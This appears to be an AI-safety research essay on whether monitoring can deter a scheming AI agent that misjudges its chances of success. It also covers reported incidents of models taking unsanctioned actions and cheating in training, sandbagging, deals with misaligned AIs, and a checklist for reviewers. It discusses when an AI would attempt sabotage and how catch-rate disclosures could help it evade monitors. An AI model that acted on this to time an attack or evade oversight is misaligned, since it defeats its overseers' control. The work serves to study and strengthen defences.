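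These numbers make overconfidence look safer than it is, because the second agent's error is large enough to make it act when it has almost no chance of success. An agent that overrates its odds by 20 points would not act then, but it would act on a true 45% chance of success that a calibrated agent would turn down. Kaddour and colleagues measured larger gaps on coding tasks, yet the models still solved 22% to 35% of the tasks. If sabotage succeeded at similar rates, many first attempts would succeed, and those could not be relied on as warnings.

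The patient agent is dangerous because it is calibrated and can also tell the five good opportunities from the rest. A calibrated agent that couldn't tell them apart would give all 1,000 the average odds of about 1.3% and never act.

### When a failed attempt helps the developer

A failed attempt is useful only if it does little harm, someone recognises it as deliberate, and the developer changes something as a result. If the overconfident agent's first attempt has a 1% chance of success and a failure does a tenth as much harm as a success, the expected harm from that attempt is about eleven times what it would be if failures were harmless.

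The other two conditions can be combined in one number. Let *r* be the chance that a failed attempt leads staff to fix the agent. If the agent keeps making attempts with true odds of 1% until it either succeeds or staff fix it, its chance of eventually succeeding is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*r*)

| Chance that a failure leads to a fix | Chance that the agent eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
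| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |

If staff recognise half of the failures as deliberate, and fix the agent after a fifth of those, *r* is 10%. The developer can therefore tolerate missing some failures, but not missing almost all of them.

Staff may also react too slowly. If 20 copies of the agent each make an attempt before anyone reacts to the first, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. Several copies can easily misbehave in the same way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the test's 43 runs.

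Fixing an overconfident misaligned agent requires removing its goal. If retraining only teaches the agent that its odds were poor, it becomes a calibrated agent that will wait for a better chance. The attempts would stop in either case, so the developer couldn't tell from that alone whether the goal was gone.

### Whether clumsy attempts would come first

Some early writers on AI risk expected that any evidence would arrive too late to be a useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and says that it made preparing for warnings look pointless. According to the post, the view is weaker now that AI abilities have turned out to be uneven and progress may be slower than these writers assumed.

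In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that warnings are likely because the AI that most overestimates its chances attacks first, just as the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction in the winner's curse. In a toy simulation, 1,000 scheming AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare before they have an 80% chance of defeating humanity. The correct answer is ten years, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, which is far too early to work.

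The result depends on the number of independent forecasters. With ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years. With three, there is a decent chance that the first attacker is ready. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so a thousand copies may be closer to three independent forecasters than to a thousand. titotal also found that the AIs can win if abilities improve quickly and the early models are not too far wrong. In one run, the preparation needed fell from 100 years to one over 50 years, and the first attack came from a late, accurate model. When it started at 70 years instead, an early model attacked too soon.

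The danger depends on whether models learn to judge their odds before or after they become able to succeed. If they learn before, developers may see no failed attempts before a successful one, even if the models' capabilities grow gradually. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny usually know when they are too few and keep quiet until enough others have joined, so the captain may see no failed mutiny first.

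Early failures could also make the threat seem smaller than it is, because the model that is worst at judging its odds is probably bad at attacking too, and its attempt may look laughable. titotal accepts this if scheming AIs are rare, but thinks a series of ever stronger attacks would be hard to ignore. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* is more pessimistic. It argues that the term "warning shot" is circular in practice, because people say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot, but count an event as one only if it convinces them.

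A simulation by the research group EleutherAI, which tracks the share of AI development work done by systems that undermine oversight, supports a middle position. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, so it is some evidence of that amount, but every safe path in the simulation has an unsafe one that looks almost the same. The inputs are rough estimates, and the simulation covers gradual loss of control more than single attempts. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a developer could judge its own safety by counting failures.

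### How developers responded to misconduct in 2025 and 2026

Recent incidents give some evidence of how developers treat failures, although nobody has shown that any of them involved scheming. In the four best-documented incidents, Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found that the models had not tried to conceal evidence and had no goals beyond their assigned task.

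Some of these incidents did real harm. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and another got into a security vendor's database. UK AISI says its July 2026 incident caused no real-world harm, though a model attempted a serious attack.

Anthropic was slow to recognize the misalignment in these incidents. It found one of the four, from January 2026, only in August, because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. In July, it had described the other three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it concluded instead that the models had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Some of its newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted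 the model's claim that nothing around it was real.

A scheming model could also excuse its misconduct by claiming that it thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking this. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right to me, because otherwise the model's own account would determine whether its misconduct counts as evidence.

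Developers did make changes once they recognised a problem, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases. The company noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, tended to cheat on its tasks, and has since been building tools to catch such behaviour. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating. After the July incidents it paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, paused its riskier training for several weeks, and built a monitor that blocks attempts to break out of a test. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer.

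After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added training and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model fell short on safety. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its task. Jackson approves of the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. The objection matters here because a developer that depends on failures for warning also loses money by acting on them.

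None of these fixes was complete. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5 at the end of August, while the company worked on rules for how they should use it. An overconfident model could therefore realistically go back to work after a failure. On this evidence, developers are better at responding to misconduct than at recognising it, and a scheming model's misconduct would be harder to recognise.

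### Underconfidence as an accidental safeguard

A model can also underestimate its odds. Suppose an attempt has a 70% chance of success, but the model estimates 40% and holds back. The next version has the same goals and skill and faces the same monitors, but it estimates 65%, so it acts and probably succeeds. The developer would probably have credited the monitors for the first version's good behavior.

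Underconfidence may even be most common where it protects developers most. Michael and colleagues found that models tended to be underconfident on easier questions. If the pattern holds for sabotage, a model would underrate its odds mainly when weak monitoring makes sabotage easy. But nobody designed this protection, and it could disappear without anyone noticing.

Developers have commercial reasons to get rid of underconfidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that underconfident models call on outside tools for tasks they could do alone, which wastes time and computing power. A developer that trained this habit away to save money might also make a scheming model bolder. Switching models could have the same effect, since *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* found that some frontier models lean towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence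 when choosing what to attempt.

### How long poor self-knowledge might limit the risk

Barkan and colleagues argue that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment, because a model that can't tell when it will fail makes bad decisions when failure has serious consequences. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities has to know which questions it would get right in order to reach a chosen score. If it overrates itself, it also fails questions it meant to pass, and its score is suspiciously low. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post to their paper, a simulated Claude Opus 4 that aimed for GPT-4.1's score on a coding test ended up well below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

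The same researchers warn that calibration could improve rapidly. Future models will probably read in their training data that language models are overconfident, and they could lower their estimates in response. The companion post estimates how much this correction would add to a model's earnings on contracts like those in the paper. If GPT-4.1 took its own estimates at face value, it would accept every contract and earn nothing on average. With a stricter threshold that allowed for its overconfidence, it would earn about 10 cents per contract, a fifth of what it would earn with perfect self-knowledge. Most of the possible gain must therefore come from better discrimination between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail, which is harder to learn from a published average.

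The simple correction would be enough for the overconfident agent at the online shop, though. It already rates the good opportunities above the bad ones, so once it subtracted 60 points, it would behave exactly like the calibrated agent.

Some evidence suggests that models' overconfidence will not improve quickly. *MIRROR* (2026) tested 16 models from eight laboratories and found systematic overconfidence that neither feedback nor greater scale removed. Michael and colleagues add that training on human ratings might make models express more confidence if people prefer answers that sound sure. But developers also want agents that recognize when a task is beyond them, and they can train for that directly.

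Nobody knows how soon models will stop misjudging their odds of success, and the change might go unnoticed. An overconfident misaligned model that became calibrated would stop making subversion attempts that are likely to fail, which would look like an improvement in its alignment. A developer reassured by models' poor self-knowledge would therefore have to measure that self-knowledge again in every new model.

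## Repairing a safety argument that relies on deterrence

Suppose, as before, that the coding agent at the online shop has a threshold of 60%. Its true odds of success are 20%, but it believes they are 70%, so it makes an attempt. The developer can stop relying on the agent's beliefs, try to correct them, or change the values S, F and H that set the threshold.

### Relying on prevention instead

The most secure repair is to rely on prevention alone and assume that the agent will make every attempt it can. The safety argument then doesn't depend on whether the agent puts its odds of success at 20% or 70%.

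Few monitors are good enough to make the safety argument work without deterrence. If each attempt has a true 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. To get that below 5%, the developer would have to cut the true chance per attempt to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the developer could limit the agent's access so that a success would do little harm. Deterrence is appealing because it seems to let developers use weaker monitors.

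An argument from prevention depends on the developer's calibration instead of the agent's. It can still fail if the developer misjudges the odds that an attack will succeed, for example because the agent thinks of an attack that nobody tested. But this is an improvement, because a developer can hire outsiders to look for its mistakes, while a scheming model has reason to hide what it believes.

### Correcting the agent's estimate

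Training on outcomes can lower *p*, the agent's perceived odds. Hathidara had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, estimate its chance of completing a household task after each action in a text-based game. After the game ended, each estimate received a reward of 1 minus its Brier score. On average, this reward is highest when the agent states its true odds. An agent with true odds of 20% averages 0.84 by saying 20%, but only 0.59 by saying 70%.

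The model's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the model completed about as many tasks as before. If similar training only halved the coding agent's 50-point error, the agent's perceived odds of success would fall to 45%, well below its threshold.

Much of the improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Learning how rarely it completes household tasks doesn't teach a model how rarely it would get past a monitor. The trained model was also still overconfident when its confidence was highest, which is when an agent is most likely to act. The developer could instead train the coding agent on staged sabotage, but this would also teach it which kinds of sabotage work.

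A calibrated agent may also wait until its odds are good, and Hathidara's training would help it choose when to act. After training, the model's AUROC at the first step, before any feedback from the game, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The model became better at recognising which tasks it would complete, but in the household game it got no better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

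A better estimate of its odds deters an agent only if the agent uses it to decide. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), language models chose fairly rationally when they faced a pure gamble, but not when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence. Newer models seem to connect their beliefs and choices more closely. Simpler corrections, such as warning an agent about overconfidence or telling it to look for faults in its plan, have helped officials and models somewhat on harmless tasks. But a scheming model may not apply them to sabotage.

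### Telling the agent how strong the monitoring is

If the agent overrates its odds because it underrates the monitors, the developer could tell it how many attacks the monitors catch. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better to reduce disagreement about who would win a conflict. Better measurements help here only if the agent sees the results and believes them.

Merely claiming that the monitors are strong won't persuade the agent, since a developer with weak monitors would make the same claim. Suppose again that attempts succeed 20% of the time against strong monitors and 80% of the time against weak ones. If the agent puts its odds of success at 70%, it is about 83% sure that the monitors are weak.

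An outside audit of the monitors could persuade the agent not to act. If the agent believes that strong monitors pass the audit 90% of the time and weak ones 10%, a pass lowers its perceived odds of success to 41%, and it holds back. But if it believes that weak monitors pass half the time, perhaps because the developer chose the auditor, its perceived odds fall only to 64%, and it still acts. The developer also can't publish only the good results, because the agent may learn to treat a missing result as a sign that the monitors are weak.

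The developer controls nearly everything the agent reads, including the audit report, so the agent has reason to doubt it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) discusses this problem for promises to pay an AI, and suggests putting evidence into public records that are hard to fake and reserving certain channels for true messages. Developers would have to keep such a channel separate from their staged attacks, which work only if the agent mistakes them for real opportunities.

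Disclosing even the monitors' catch rates can help the agent evade them. If it learns that they catch 95% of one kind of attack and 60% of another, it will choose the second kind. Learning the true rates can also weaken deterrence. An agent that had overestimated the monitors would raise its estimate of its odds of success, and one that had never considered breaking the rule might start to, as some purchasing assistants did when they learned that a fine was small and unlikely.

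### Making it worth more to hold back

A reward for good behaviour raises H. If H rises from 60 to 80, the threshold rises to 80%, so an agent that puts its odds of success at 70% holds back.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes how such a deal might work. The developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI stops sabotaging its work, reveals that it is misaligned, or helps make later models safe. The foundation invests most of the money until better tools can establish whether the AI kept its side of the deal. The AI can then spend the money on anything harmless.

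Redwood Research has in mind early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and can expect more capable models to replace them. Such a model has few good alternatives to a deal, but an overconfident one may think it has many. The coding agent would need no reward if it knew its true odds. Because it puts them at 70%, the developer has to raise H above 70.

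The agent will also discount a promise it doubts. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will pay, the reward has to be worth 40 to raise H by 20. Holding back and getting paid would then be worth 100, as much as successful sabotage. If the agent trusts the developer less, the reward has to be larger, but Redwood Research notes that implausibly high offers may be harder to believe. It considers credible commitment the main obstacle to deals. The foundation is meant to help, because the AI has to rely more on the foundation's trustees than on the developer.

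*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding this problem by favouring deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. This works for a model that reveals a security flaw for immediate payment, but less well for deterrence, which requires the agent to refrain from misbehaving for as long as it runs. A regular wage might be a good compromise, since each payment adds to the developer's record of paying and the agent always has the next one to lose.

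An agent could also sabotage the shop secretly and still collect the reward. A reward worth 20 then raises S to 120 and H to 80, so the threshold is only 80/120, or 67%, and the agent acts. Delaying payment until after an investigation prevents this only if the agent expects the investigation to succeed. The deal would then depend on the agent's beliefs about detection, although it was supposed to make those beliefs less important. Rewards could also lead harmless models to claim that they are scheming, so Redwood Research leans towards paying only models that really are scheming and can help.

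Legal rights might make promises to AI systems more credible. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems with roughly human abilities should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. In their model, humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack.

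Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off may not prevent this. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI systems, and keep more than 3,000 to make the arrangement worthwhile for themselves. They can do both if they start with 5,000, but not if they start with 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because humans lose whatever the AI systems gain from it. Contracts are different because both sides gain from each trade, and an attack would end all future trade.

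Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, since the victim of a breach could no longer sue. Peace would have to depend on the value of future trade. That value is small for a model its developer will replace next month, and a model that overestimates its chance of winning a conflict may give up future trade by mistake.

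### Making failure worse

A harsher penalty lowers F. If F falls from 0 to −50, the threshold rises to

(60 + 50) / (100 + 50) ≈ 73%

and the agent just holds back at perceived odds of 70%.

Penalties have the least effect on the most overconfident agents, because an agent weighs a penalty by how likely it thinks it is to fail. A penalty of 50 lowers the value of an attempt by 15 for an agent that sees a 70% chance of success, but by only 5 for one that sees a 90% chance. A reward for holding back keeps its full value whatever the agent thinks its odds are.

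False alarms weaken penalties further. If staff wrongly punish one in ten agents that hold back, the value of holding back falls to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−50) = 49. This lowers the threshold to 66%, so the agent acts.

It isn't clear what a developer could threaten. Salib and Goldstein argue that further sanctions add little deterrence if a misaligned AI already expects its owner to switch it off. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more optimistic example, in which an AI that wants only to make paperclips needs zinc that humans own. If humans can credibly punish theft, the AI does better by buying the zinc. The two arguments differ mainly in what they assume will happen to an AI that behaves well. The paperclip maker can keep pursuing its goal if it trades, so it has something to lose, while Salib and Goldstein's AI expects to be switched off anyway.

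A developer may therefore have to give a model something before threatening to take it away. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities through which AI agents could hold assets that could be legally confiscated. One objection is that the assets might help an agent that is secretly scheming become strong enough to act sooner. *How to Count AIs* replies that such an agent would otherwise gather resources in less visible ways.

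Lowering the coding agent's F from 0 to −50 is also much harder to defend ethically than withholding a reward. An F of 0 already includes retraining or withdrawal, so the developer would have to do something that the agent wanted to avoid even more. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer, or will be able to. If they can, such a punishment might be cruel, and false alarms would lead the developer to inflict it on models that had done nothing wrong.

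### Training the model to avoid risk

A risk-averse agent gains less from a very large prize, which brings S closer to H. If S falls from 100 to 75 while H stays at 60, the threshold rises from 60% to 80%.

Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to value each extra dollar of their own less than the last. In their main example, the value of wealth *w* in dollars is

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

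Such a risk-averse AI can get a utility of at most 1 from any outcome, and $400 already gives it 0.98. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would demand more than half the universe to hold back. Smaller payments are also easier to promise credibly, so risk aversion would make deals more practical.

Overconfidence can still defeat this repair. However much the developer offers, cooperation can't be worth more to the AI than the probability *q* it gives to getting paid. If failure is worth nothing to the AI, no payment will make it hold back unless *q* is higher than its perceived odds of success. At perceived odds of 70%, an AI that is 90% sure of payment needs only about $150. If it is 65% sure, no sum is enough, although $37 would be enough if it knew its true odds were 20%. Thornley and MacAskill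 recommend paying far more than the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge an AI's confidence, but paying more doesn't help if the AI's perceived odds are higher than *q*.

Developers can train a model to be cautious on small gambles, but they need that caution to last when the prize is enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to choose cautiously when prizes were at most $100, then had it choose between cooperating for a modest payment and rebelling for an astronomically large one. The best training methods raised its cooperation rate from 2% to about 70%. That is a large effect given the jump in stakes, but a model that still rebels about 30% of the time is not safe, and the researchers don't yet consider the method a reliable failsafe.

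Some larger models already become more cautious as the stakes rise. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain sum and an even chance of a low or high payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 all became more risk-averse as the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, they valued the gamble at 8% to 24% less than its average payoff. They were still far less cautious than an AI with Thornley and MacAskill's function, which would have valued the gamble at barely more than its minimum payoff of $5 million, or about 50% less than the average.

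Newer models tend to be more risk-neutral than older ones on small gambles, apparently because they calculate the average payoff and choose by it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) likewise found that models trained to reason chose more rationally than conversational ones, and identified training in mathematics as a likely cause. Training for capability might therefore work against training for caution. In one experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, five of the nine models were also less cautious with their own tokens than with a person's, which is discouraging because a scheming model would be gambling for itself. But the researchers warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what models do as agents.

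A model that is already scheming could also fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill think that training models to be risk-averse would make ambitious scheming less likely, but they don't rule it out. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of them was unsure whether this training could make superintelligent systems reliably cautious in situations far from those they were trained on.

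Successful training might also remove the warning that a failed rebellion would give developers. A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, objected that a risk-averse AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that developers could pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment, which would warn them without the damage of a rebellion. This would work only while the AI had more confidence in the offer than in its chances of rebelling successfully.

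### A checklist for reviewers

An agent's estimates vary, so moving their average below the threshold is not enough. The table's figures are based on the same assumption as before, that random errors have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Repair | Average perceived odds | Threshold | Agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 75% of opportunities |
| Halve the error | 45% | 60% | 16% |
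| Raise H to 80 | 70% | 80% | 25% |
| Lower F to −50 | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| All three changes | 45% | 87% | 0.3% |

Even with all three changes, the agent has a 94% chance of making at least one attempt in 1,000 independent opportunities. To keep that chance below 5%, its average estimate would have to be 58 points below its threshold. The required margin is 39 points for ten opportunities and 25 for one. An agent that occasionally overestimates its odds wildly would need larger margins.

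A reviewer can work through the following steps.

1. Ask what would happen if the agent made every attempt it could. At the shop, one attempt in five would succeed. If that is acceptable, the argument doesn't need deterrence.
2. Check that the agent responds to the chance of detection and to the size of the penalty, and not just to a reminder of the rule. If it doesn't, reject the argument.
3. Ask how the developer measured the true odds, and whether people who didn't build the monitors designed some of the attacks.
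4. Ask for the agent's perceived odds of getting past these monitors, including how much they vary between copies and situations. Results from ordinary coding tasks are not a substitute. Compare the odds it states with those its choices imply.
5. Calculate the threshold with pessimistic values of S, F and H. If the coding agent expects retraining whatever it does, its threshold is 20%, not 60%.
6. Count the opportunities the agent will have, and demand the margin that goes with that number.

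The shop's argument fails because the agent's perceived odds of success, at 70%, are above even its usual threshold of 60%, which leaves no margin. If the agent were perfectly calibrated on average, the margin would be 40 points, which is enough for ten opportunities but not for 1,000. A reviewer should also reject a deterrence argument if the developer has never measured the agent's perceived odds, however good the monitors are. If a single success would do irreversible harm, even a 5% chance of an attempt may be too high, so the developer also needs to show that the attempt would fail.
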